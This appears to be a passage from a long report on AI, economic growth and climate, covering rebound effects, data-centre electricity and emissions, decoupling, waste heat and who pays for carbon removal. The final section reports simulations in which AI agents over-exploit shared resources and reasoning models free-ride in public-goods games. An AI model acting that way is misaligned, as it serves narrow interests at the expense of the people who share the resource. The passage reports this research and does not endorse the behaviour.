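Suppose engineers make a process *f* times as efficient, and the price of its product falls by the same factor. Buyers then want *f*^*e* times as much of it, where *e* measures how strongly demand responds to price. Each unit takes only 1/*f* as much of the resource, so total resource use changes by a factor of

*f*^*e* ÷ *f* = *f*^(*e* − 1)

A thirteenfold gain in efficiency cuts resource use by 72% if *e* is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if *e* is 1, and roughly doubles it if *e* is 1.3. Demand usually responds less to efficiency gains once people have enough. American homes use much less electricity for lighting than they did before LED bulbs, because few people want their living rooms six times as bright.

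Cheap labour could raise resource use more than efficiency does. If robots halved the price of a house without reducing the concrete in it, no saving would offset the extra demand, and material use would rise by a factor of *f*^*e*. Even if *e* were only 0.5, halving the price would increase the use of building material by about 40%.

### How much of the saving survives

A driver with a more efficient car may drive further, or may spend the money saved on a flight. Factories that need less fuel can sell more cheaply and expand. Economists call the total effect of all these responses the economy-wide rebound, and express it as the share of the expected energy saving that doesn't occur.

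Many estimates of rebound come from computer models of a whole economy. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every industry became 5% more efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run, so the rebound grew from 30% to 50%. In a similar simulation for Spain, the long-run rebound was 87%. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed this research in 2021 and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings from efficiency, and that many global energy forecasts omit much of this effect.

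Statistical studies of actual energy use tend to find an even larger effect. Anne Berner and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 78–101% of the saving disappeared within two years in the United States and four large European countries. Their method treats changes in energy use that prices and output don't explain as changes in efficiency, so it may count unrelated changes as well. But with estimates this high, it isn't safe to count on keeping more than half of an energy saving unless a tax or a cap holds demand down.

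Rebound does less harm when the cheaper product is also cleaner. A country that replaced coal power with solar and then used twice as much electricity would still emit far less carbon dioxide. Generating the extra electricity would require more land and metals.

### AI gets cheaper and uses more power

AI is a current test of Jevons's argument. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for each task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

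If energy per task fell tenfold while electricity use grew by half, these data centres did about 15 times as much work. That would make *e* about 1.2 in the formula, which is backfire. The true response to price is probably weaker, because AI also became much more capable during the year, so people would have used more of it even if the price had not changed.

Part of the growth comes from harder tasks. If a simple AI answer replaced every ordinary web search, those answers would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But making a video, reasoning through a long problem or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

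The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 in 2025. Shortages of chips, memory and grid connections make much faster growth unlikely before then, though the agency sees room for it afterwards. Most of the growth in electricity demand comes from elsewhere. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world consumption will rise by 3.6% this year and 3.8% next year, with industry, appliances, cooling and electric vehicles also contributing. If data centres grow at their average pace to 2030, they would account for less than a tenth of that increase.

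*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds AI to GCAM, a widely used model of energy, land and climate. The model calculates AI's electricity use by multiplying the amount of computing by the energy each computation takes. In the baseline, American AI data centres use about 830 terawatt-hours in 2050, a tenth of the country's electricity. Changing how strongly demand is assumed to respond to price moves that figure by no more than 5%, while changing the assumed response to income gives results ranging from 56% below the baseline to 146% above it.

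AI-enabled abundance would raise incomes enormously. The study's central assumption is that a 10% rise in income increases demand for computing by about 27%. In an economy eight times as large, demand would be about 180 times as high. If the energy per computation kept halving every 2.3 years, as in the study's fastest case, efficiency gains would take about 18 years to offset that increase. These responses are assumptions, and nobody has observed how people spend an income that grows so fast. If they hold, a tax on electricity would probably do little to restrain AI's use of it.

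### Does AI save more carbon than it emits?

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories 9,946 data centres and uses features such as liquid cooling to identify those built for AI. It estimates that running the AI sites released 20.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024 and will release 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies. If grids followed a path to net zero by 2050, the 2030 figure would be 48.3 million. It would be lower still if developers weren't building their own gas plants. Companies in a hurry prefer to burn gas on site because a new transmission line can take four to eight years in a rich country.

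*The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) also counts the emissions from making servers and building data centres. Under the IEA's growth scenarios, the total reaches 350–1,250 million tonnes a year by 2035. In the worst case, based on the growth the industry promotes, data centres could use up the world's entire carbon budget for 2040. That case is more a warning about the industry's plans than a forecast, because the shortages the IEA describes would hinder that growth.

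Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Green and intelligent* that AI could save much more than this. They estimate that by 2035 it could cut emissions from electricity, food and cars by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year, compared with the path that countries' climate pledges imply.

| Estimate | What it covers | Billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Running AI-focused data centres, 2030 | 0.07 added |
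| IEA | Running all data centres, 2035 | 0.35 added |
| Vanderbauwhede | Building and running data centres, IEA scenarios, 2035 | 0.35–1.25 added |
| Stern and colleagues | Powering data centres and AI, 2035 | 0.4–1.6 added |
| Stern and colleagues | Using AI in electricity, food and cars, 2035 | 3.2–5.4 saved |

The savings are much less certain than the emissions. Up to 3 billion tonnes would come from meat and dairy substitutes, if AI makes them tastier and, in the most hopeful case, as cheap as the originals. They would then have 27–50% of the market by 2035, which is hard to believe after the factory closures of the past two years. Another 1.8 billion tonnes would come from forecasting and grid management that raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. AI can reduce the amount of power that grids turn away, but it can't increase the amount of sunlight available. The remaining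 0.5–0.6 billion tonnes would come from shared cars and cheaper electric ones.

Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound and the use of AI in polluting industries. In 2019 ExxonMobil and Microsoft said that cloud computing and data analysis could raise output from Exxon's wells in the Permian Basin by the equivalent of up to 50,000 barrels of oil a day. Burning that much oil would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than a third of what AI-focused data centres emitted in 2024, though some of the extra oil would replace oil from other producers. Burning oil and gas releases about 20 billion tonnes a year. If AI made them cheap enough for people to burn 5% more, the extra billion tonnes would cancel between a fifth and a third of the savings.

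AI could therefore still reduce emissions over the next decade, but only if governments and companies use it for that purpose. The AI industry's growth will add emissions whether or not they do.

Faster economic growth could matter more than either. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model. It assumes weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne and rises slowly. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, it adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100. If it works like a new industrial revolution, and income per person is growing by 4.1% a year by then, it adds 0.8°C. In that case, AI would have to cut the carbon emitted per dollar of output by around 90% to cancel the warming it adds.

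The model's baseline is pessimistic. Even without AI, its emissions rise to 62 billion tonnes a year by 2100, over 40% more than now, although actual emissions have barely grown in the past decade. The results also depend heavily on policy. Climate costs offset about a quarter of the economic gains from the industrial-revolution kind of AI if policy is weak, but about 1% under the best carbon tax.

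### Emissions now and the remedy later

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026) that data centres burn fossil fuel today, while the AGI that might solve the climate problem may never come or may come too late. Emissions would have to fall by 18% before the end of the decade to leave even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Hattiangadi and colleagues call the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless". They say that nobody knows how to build it, and that an ability to write and debug code gives no reason to think AI systems will work it out for themselves. This is too strong, given the progress of 2026. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents doing research at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models,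 with methods that outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. AI can plainly do more original research than Hattiangadi and colleagues allow, though they are right that unknown bottlenecks may remain, and robots are still far behind software.

Their point about timing doesn't depend on these doubts, because even if AGI arrived in 2030, somebody would still have to build the power stations and capture plants. But the emissions from computing are too small to give the argument much support. If data centres emitted 1.6 billion tonnes a year, the highest figure in the table, for a decade, they would warm the planet by less than 0.01°C. The objection is much stronger against a fossil-fuelled industrial explosion, which on Binder's timetable would release 440 billion tonnes in six years.

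### Can economies grow without more carbon and materials?

Economists call it relative decoupling when an economy grows faster than its use of a resource, and absolute decoupling when the economy grows while that use falls. Only absolute decoupling reduces the pressure on the planet.

Absolute decoupling has begun for carbon dioxide in many places. The Global Carbon Project finds countries on every continent whose emissions are falling while their economies grow. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand. Total emissions, including those from deforestation, rose by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before.

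Moving factories abroad explains only part of the improvement. In a 2023 study, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel counted the emissions from making imported goods and still found that 11 rich countries had cut emissions while their economies grew. But at their 2013–2019 pace, those countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%.

Faster growth makes it harder to decouple emissions from output. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and emissions are nearly flat, so carbon dioxide per dollar of output is falling by about 2.6% a year. At 10% growth, carbon dioxide per dollar would have to fall by 9% a year to keep emissions level, and by 29% a year if output doubled every two years. A fast-growing economy also replaces its equipment sooner, which would help if the new equipment were clean.

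The record on materials is worse. World extraction has more than tripled since 1970. Output has grown faster, so some relative decoupling has occurred, but Stern and colleagues cite a UN projection that resource use will rise another 60% by 2060. Some rich countries seem to use less material as they grow, but much of the apparent saving comes from importing goods mined and manufactured elsewhere. In 2015, Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues counted the materials behind those imports and found that countries with 10% higher national income used about 6% more material. If that relationship held, an economy eight times as large would use about three and a half times as much material.

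Carbon emissions are easier to cut than material use, because a kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same work as one from coal, while nothing similar can replace the bulk of a building. Demand for some materials does level off, and in several rich countries the steel in use has settled at somewhat over 10 tonnes per person. People need only so many cars and bridges, but demand from factories that build more factories has no such natural limit.

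Forecasts based on today's AI are a poor guide to an automated economy. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth will raise world energy demand by only 1–4% by 2035, and that known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy, so the savings might roughly offset the increase. The increase is small because the agency expects most of the growth in office work and other services, which use little energy. Robots would bring growth to energy-intensive industries such as construction, machinery and metals.

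### Heat from unending growth

Suppose all the carbon problems were solved and energy use kept growing. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At 20 terawatts, that heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which hardly matters. One petawatt (1,000 terawatts) is 50 times as much:

10¹⁵ W ÷ (5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 2 W/m²

The extra carbon dioxide in the air now traps about 2.3 watts per square metre. If the climate responded to waste heat in the same way, a petawatt of it would eventually warm the planet by about 1.5°C. The table shows how long energy use would take, at different growth rates, to reach a petawatt and to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

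| Growth in energy use | One petawatt (50 times present use) | All incoming sunlight (8,700 times present use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% a year, as in the past decade | 280 years | 650 years |
| 2.3% a year, near the long-run average | 170 years | 400 years |
| 15% a year | 28 years | 65 years |
| Doubling every two years | 11 years | 26 years |
| Doubling every year | Under 6 years | 13 years |

The 15% rate comes from Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026). They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, and then to determine how fast the world's total use grows. The date means little because it rests on extending a small industry's recent growth by a quarter of a century. Their comparison of limits is more useful. Fusion could draw on the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater, which holds over 20 million times as much energy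 as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium. Their formulas imply that the deuterium would last more than 900 years at the growth rate of the past 60 years. But waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in roughly half that time.

Waste heat escapes to space instead of building up for centuries as carbon dioxide does, so turning off the machines would end the heating. In a speculative essay, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) warn that waste heat could push ecosystems into abrupt collapse, but they don't estimate the level at which this would happen. They expect AI to save more energy than it uses at first, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships, but they expect the expansion of automated production to cancel that gain later.

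How much heat energy use adds depends largely on the source. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in matter. Solar panels use light that was already arriving, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway. Zhu and Zhu are not quite right that this makes solar power thermodynamically safe, because panels are darker than many of the surfaces they cover, so they absorb more sunlight.

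A square metre of pale desert that receives 200 watts of sunlight reflects about 70 watts. A solar panel in its place reflects about 20, so it adds about 50 watts of heat to supply 40 watts of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 100 watts to supply the same 40. Over dark soil or sea, the panel would add almost no heat, and in a desert its owner could offset the added heat by laying something white between the rows of panels.

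Solar panels would compete with farms and forests for land long before the heat mattered. Producing a petawatt would take 25 million square kilometres of panels, an area the size of North America.

### Moving industry into space

People who want growth to continue often reply that industry can move off the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine swarms of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Smith works for Blue Origin, the rocket company whose founder, Jeff Bezos, has long wanted to move heavy industry into space.

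Computing is the best candidate, because a data centre in orbit can send its results home by radio and leave its heat in space. It can't cool itself with air or water, so it has to radiate the heat from large panels. Radiating a gigawatt at room temperature takes a little over a square kilometre of panel with both sides facing space. Zhu and Zhu add that the data centre must run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. That looks manageable, because a very large rocket burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of cargo, so equipment that uses 100 watts per kilogram would make up for its launch in about two months.

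Most of what people need is harder to move off Earth. Homes have to be heated where people live, and power beamed down from orbit turns into heat on Earth. Steel made in space would not need furnaces or mines on Earth, but a company that moved its steelworks there would pay the whole cost while everyone else shared the benefit.

Expanding into space would also just postpone the end of exponential growth. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in 44 years. At the growth rate of the past 60 years, that would take about 1,400 years. Further growth would then require reaching other stars, and eventually travelling faster than light.

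## Who would pay for the remedies, and when?

Even in a very rich economy, somebody would have to pay to remove its carbon dioxide. Whether a country would pay depends on what removal costs, how much damage each tonne would do, and how much of that damage would fall on the country itself.

### The threshold for acting alone

The social cost of carbon, *D*, is the money value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does, added up over every country and every future year. (Economists count distant years for less, because money invested today will have grown by then.) If removing a tonne costs *c*, the world as a whole gains when *c* < *D*. A country that bears a share *s* of the damage gains from paying by itself only when

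*c* < *sD*

Suppose *D* is $200 and the country bears 15% of the damage, which is roughly right for the United States or the European Union. Its threshold is then $30. If removal costs between $30 and $200 a tonne, it would benefit the world, but the country would lose money by paying for it alone, just as one of Hardin's herders would lose by reseeding the pasture alone. If *D* is $1,000, the threshold rises to $150. One large country would then gain by paying for removal at $100 a tonne, a plausible price if robots build the plants, even if no other country helped.

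AI-enabled abundance lowers *c*. It also raises *D* if damage grows with income, since a flood destroys more in a rich city than in a poor one. If damage grew in proportion to income, an economy eight times as large would have a threshold of $240 instead of $30.

The rise would probably be smaller, because rich people can afford sea walls and air conditioning. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, assume that if a country's income is 10% higher, the share it loses to the same warming is about 3.5% smaller. An eightfold increase in income then raises damage less than fourfold, and the threshold reaches only about $114. A small minority of the studies they cite assume instead that damage rises faster than income. That could be true of damage to nature, since factories can't make more coral reefs and people may value the surviving ones more as other things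 get cheaper.

Uneven growth would also change each country's share of the damage. If one country's robots made it half of the world economy, it might bear about half of the damage. With *D* at $200, it would then gain from paying for removal at any price under $100. The race for growth makes restraint difficult, but it could also give the winner a good reason to pay for removal.

### How much damage a tonne does

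In 2018, Katharine Ricke and colleagues published the first country-by-country estimates of the damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. They combined climate models with statistics on how each country's growth had varied with its weather. Their central estimate of the damage worldwide was $417 a tonne. India bore $86 of that, the United States $48 and Saudi Arabia $47, while Brazil, China and the United Arab Emirates bore $24 each. Canada, Russia and northern Europe were estimated to gain from warming. If each country taxed its emissions only for the damage they did to that country, the taxes would reflect about 5% of the damage to the world.

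On these figures, no country would pay $100 a tonne by itself. But the six worst-affected countries lose about $250 a tonne between them, so all six would gain if they split the cost in proportion to their losses. Two of the six, however, get much of their income from selling oil.

Agarwala and Tol object that Ricke's team used a faulty statistical model, which overstates the damage in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. Their figure for the world is $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If they are right, even the world as a whole would lose money on removal at any price anyone expects. They acknowledge that their figure is low compared with others, mainly because they assume growth makes people less vulnerable.

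*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) is at the other extreme. Most earlier studies measured how a country's output changed when that country had a hot year. Bilal and Känzig argue that this misses much of the harm, because storms, droughts and downpours depend on the temperature of the whole planet, especially the oceans. They instead measured how output changed after years when the whole world was unusually warm or cool, for instance because of El Niño or a volcanic eruption.

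In data for 173 countries since 1960, a temporary 1°C rise in world temperature lowered output by up to 14%, with the largest loss after six years. Bilal and Känzig calculate that a permanent 1°C rise would lower it by more than 20%, compared with 1–3% in earlier work. This puts the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne. The same method gave $149 when they used each country's own temperature instead of world temperature.

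The higher figure would largely remove the free-riding problem for the biggest economies. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimate that each tonne emitted causes $226 of damage within the United States and $216 within the European Union. Comparing this damage with the cost of cutting emissions, they find that the United States would benefit from cutting its emissions by 86% whatever other countries did, and the EU from cutting its own by 84%. If damage is estimated from local temperature instead, the figures fall to 30% and 32%. A cut of about 23% would pay for itself even if warming did no harm. They apply a cost curve based on American data to Europe because they lack a comparable European one, and they note that smaller economies may not find it worthwhile to act alone.

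Their estimates have changed a good deal between versions. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported a social cost of carbon of $1,056 for the first version. By November 2024 it was $1,367, with a loss of 12% of output per degree. In the January 2026 revision, the loss per degree rose to over 20%, while the social cost fell slightly. Their 95% confidence interval for the social cost is $399 to $2,015.

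Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that nobody can reliably estimate such damage from historical data, because the effects of heat vary by place and period and a few economic disasters or miracles can sway the results. Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, a hostile commentary on this kind of research, writes that Curtin and Burgess found Bilal and Känzig's result sensitive to El Niño, the choice of years and the statistical filter. Bilal and Känzig report that their result held when they left out El Niño and eruptions, and in several periods. Pielke also complains that the $1,200 figure disappears when local temperatures replace the global average, but this objection is weak because Bilal and Känzig's main finding is that the two measures give different results. The EDHEC Climate Institute thinks Bilal and Känzig's approach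 may catch shocks common to all countries that other methods miss, though it loses regional detail.

The shortage of independent evidence is a greater worry. All 173 countries share one world temperature, so 60 years of data contain only a few dozen separate warm and cool spells. The El Niño of 1972–73 came just before an oil embargo, and the one of 1997–98 coincided with a financial crisis in Asia. Bilal and Känzig adjust for oil prices and recessions, but with so few events, some of the effect could still be coincidence. Their estimate also implies that the world would be over 20% richer today without the warming since 1960. A loss spread over 60 years is hard to notice, so that could be true, but it needs stronger evidence.

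The table shows the threshold that each estimate implies for a country bearing 15% of the damage.

| Estimate | Damage to the world per tonne | Threshold for acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwala and Tol | $2 | $0.30 |
| Bilal and Känzig, local temperature | $149 | $22 |
| Ricke and colleagues | $417 | $63 |
| Bilal and Känzig, global temperature | $1,200 | $180 |

Only the last would justify paying $100 a tonne alone. Governments also have to believe an estimate before they act on it. During Donald Trump's first term, the American government cut its official estimate of the social cost of carbon from $43 a tonne to $3–5 by counting only damage at home and discounting future damage more heavily. In 2025 his administration told federal agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a law required them to use it.

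### Why a booming economy would wait

Even a government that meant to pay would have a strong reason to put it off during an industrial explosion. Suppose capital grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, which doubles it in about 12 months and is within Binder's range. To pay for a $100 removal in five years' time, the government would need to invest only

100 × e^(−0.7 × 5) ≈ $3

today. At an ordinary interest rate of 3%, it would need $86.

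The world has to weigh this saving against the damage the tonne does in the meantime. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, leaving one tonne in the air for a year costs today's world economy roughly $1 if a degree of warming lowers output by 2%, and $11 if it lowers output by 20%. Waiting a year saves about $3 at ordinary interest rates, so the world should pay now if the higher damage estimate is right. When capital doubles every year, waiting saves about $50, which is more than either estimate of the damage, so the world would do better to wait.

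The reason to wait would weaken as the economy grew, provided that damage grew in proportion. A tonne would do more than $50 of damage a year after a little over two doublings of the economy on the higher estimate, and after five or six on the lower one. A country that counted only its own 15% of the damage would wait nearly three doublings longer. If the economy doubled every year, free-riding would therefore delay removal by about three years instead of preventing it. This is one of the better arguments for optimism, though it also depends on governments recognising the damage when it comes.

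Discounting makes sense only for harm that money can repair later. A government could therefore reasonably postpone ordinary carbon dioxide removal but pay now to prevent extinctions. It also has reason to remove some carbon dioxide sooner, because the ice sheets' tipping points are uncertain.

Waiting also relies on the boom arriving. If a government set aside $3 a tonne and growth stayed ordinary, the fund would hold about $3.50 a tonne after five years, and later governments would have to find the remaining $96.50.

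### Who buys carbon removal now

So far, most of the money has come from companies that choose to pay. Meissner, Burke and Taschini (2026), in *Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration*, studied durable carbon dioxide removal, which stores carbon for centuries or longer. By the end of 2025, buyers had contracts for 45 million tonnes, about nine hours' worth of the world's emissions, and suppliers had delivered 1.2% of it. Nearly two-thirds of the contracted amount is due to come from facilities that burn wood or other plant matter for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. This method needs land for the fuel.

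Microsoft alone had bought 39.1 million tonnes, about 90% of the total by Meissner and colleagues' count. Christoph Gebald, co-head of Climeworks, puts Microsoft's share at about three-quarters (Jendrischik, 2026, *Kosten der CO2-Entnahme*). In 2026 Microsoft announced that it would pause new contracts because it had covered its needs. It still made at least one small deal, for about 37,000 tonnes from the Indian company Alt Carbon (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). In June, Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledged nearly $1 billion for future removal credits (Hale, 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). At Climeworks' present cost of nearly $1,000 a tonne, that would pay for about a million tonnes.

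Other buyers are unlikely to fill the gap at these prices. In its November 2026 outlook, "Intervention Needed", the research firm BloombergNEF expects the average carbon credit to cost $29.38 in 2040, Jendrischik reports, because companies want few credits and cheap ones for avoided emissions are plentiful. Even in a scenario where only carbon removal counts, the price peaks at $173.81 in 2037. Climeworks hopes to cut its cost to $400–500 by the end of this decade.

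Experience has not closed the gap either. Meissner and colleagues find that prices for most methods fall very little, or even rise, as volumes double. They attribute this to bottlenecks in the industry. Robots could ease bottlenecks in construction or equipment, but a supplier whose costs fell from $1,000 to $100 would still lose money at the price in BloombergNEF's main forecast.

Microsoft's purchases do show that some buyers consider more than the damage they would suffer themselves. A much richer world could pay for a great deal of removal by giving a small share of its income. Rich countries give roughly 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. The same share of an economy eight times as large as today's would be $2.9 trillion a year, enough to remove 29 billion tonnes at $100 each. However, recent cuts to aid budgets suggest that governments could easily withdraw such funding.

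Laws can provide steadier demand. An emissions trading system caps emissions and lets companies trade permits, as in the kind of scheme Daly described. If the government accepts a tonne of buried carbon dioxide in place of a permit, companies will pay for removal whenever it is cheaper than a permit. Japan began accepting removal credits in March 2026, and Britain plans to by the end of 2029.

Permits now cost much less than removal, so the British government intends to pay suppliers the difference. Meissner and colleagues estimate that this could cost $199 million a year between 2028 and 2032. The government plans to remove 0.51 million tonnes a year then, which would make the subsidy about $390 a tonne. The planned amount later rises to 17.4 million tonnes a year, which would cost $6.8 billion annually at the same subsidy per tonne.

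The EU wants to buy 250 million tonnes of carbon removal, more than five times the total under contract at the end of 2025. The United States, by contrast, has delayed a prize for removal purchases and cancelled several planned centres for direct air capture (Schumer, 2026, *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*).

If robots made carbon removal cheap, a strict emissions cap could replace the subsidies. ABN AMRO's *Carbon Market Strategist* forecasts an EU permit price of €183 in 2035. At that price, companies would rather pay $100 to bury a tonne of carbon dioxide than buy a permit. The bank also warns that admitting cheap credits, such as those from forests, could temporarily lower the permit price to €68 in 2032, which would weaken the incentive to cut emissions.

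A cap makes companies pay only for what they emit from now on. Most of the 1,200 billion tonnes that would have to be removed to reach 350 parts per million comes from past emissions, and many of the companies that released it no longer exist.

### Sharing the bill and penalising those who refuse

Governments could divide the bill according to blame. Agarwala and Tol calculate how much harm each country's current emissions do to others and subtract the harm that others do to it. By this measure, middle-income countries with carbon-intensive industries would owe money to both the poorest countries and the richest. Rich countries would be owed money partly because the calculation leaves out most of their past emissions, and partly because it values damage in dollars, so a flooded expensive house counts for more than a flooded shack. Agarwala and Tol acknowledge that giving more weight to poor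 people's losses would shift money towards poor countries.

If each tonne did only $2 of damage, no country would owe more than 0.58% of its yearly output, before subtracting what others owed it. The bills rise in proportion to the damage, so at $1,200 a tonne the largest would be more than three times the debtor's yearly output. No government would agree to pay that, so a scheme based on blame works worst when the damage is greatest.

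In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a climate club that relies on self-interest instead. Members agree on a carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. Suppose joining would cost a country $20 billion a year after subtracting its gains from a cooler climate, and it sells $500 billion of goods a year to members. A 5% tariff would cost its exporters $25 billion if they had to absorb it, so the country would do better to join. If robots halved that net cost of joining, a tariff of just over 2% would be enough. In Nordhaus's simulations, small tariffs brought in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but at $100 even large tariffs often failed.

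Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2024) distinguish such a club from a carbon border tax, which charges imports only for the emissions from making them. A border tax is meant to limit the harm from other countries' policies, on the assumption that those policies won't change. A club's penalty is meant to persuade those countries to join, and it ends when they do. The EU now has a border tax, and the data company LSEG says the tax has encouraged other countries to price carbon.

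Clubs could lose some of their power in an automated economy. Rich countries import many goods because wages are lower elsewhere, and with robots they could make those goods at home. A tariff would do little harm to a country with plenty of sunlight, ore and machines. Members might instead threaten to withhold advanced chips or scarce minerals, though a country cut off from them would have a strong reason to develop its own supply. A club would also have to deal with the United States, which could retaliate with tariffs of its own. In January 2026, the United States extended its withdrawal from the Paris agreement to the underlying UN climate convention.

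A club also has to know who is keeping the rules. The non-profit coalition Climate TRACE already uses AI and satellite images to estimate emissions from individual power stations and factories, which are large and hard to hide. Removal is harder to check because satellites can't measure how much gas a capture plant sends down its well, so members would need sealed meters and inspectors. Better monitoring makes a penalty fairer and more credible, but the Paris agreement has no penalty, and monitoring alone won't create one.

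Governments may eventually leave some of this bargaining to AI agents. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, groups of AI agents repeatedly chose how much to take from a shared fishery, pasture or other resource. Most groups used up the resource, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk, as people did in Ostrom's experiments, or when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often free-rode in games where players could contribute to a common fund, while some simpler models cooperated. Newer models have long since overtaken those in both experiments, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents. But even an agent that served its government perfectly would not pay more than *sD* for removal,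 unless the government told it to count the damage abroad.
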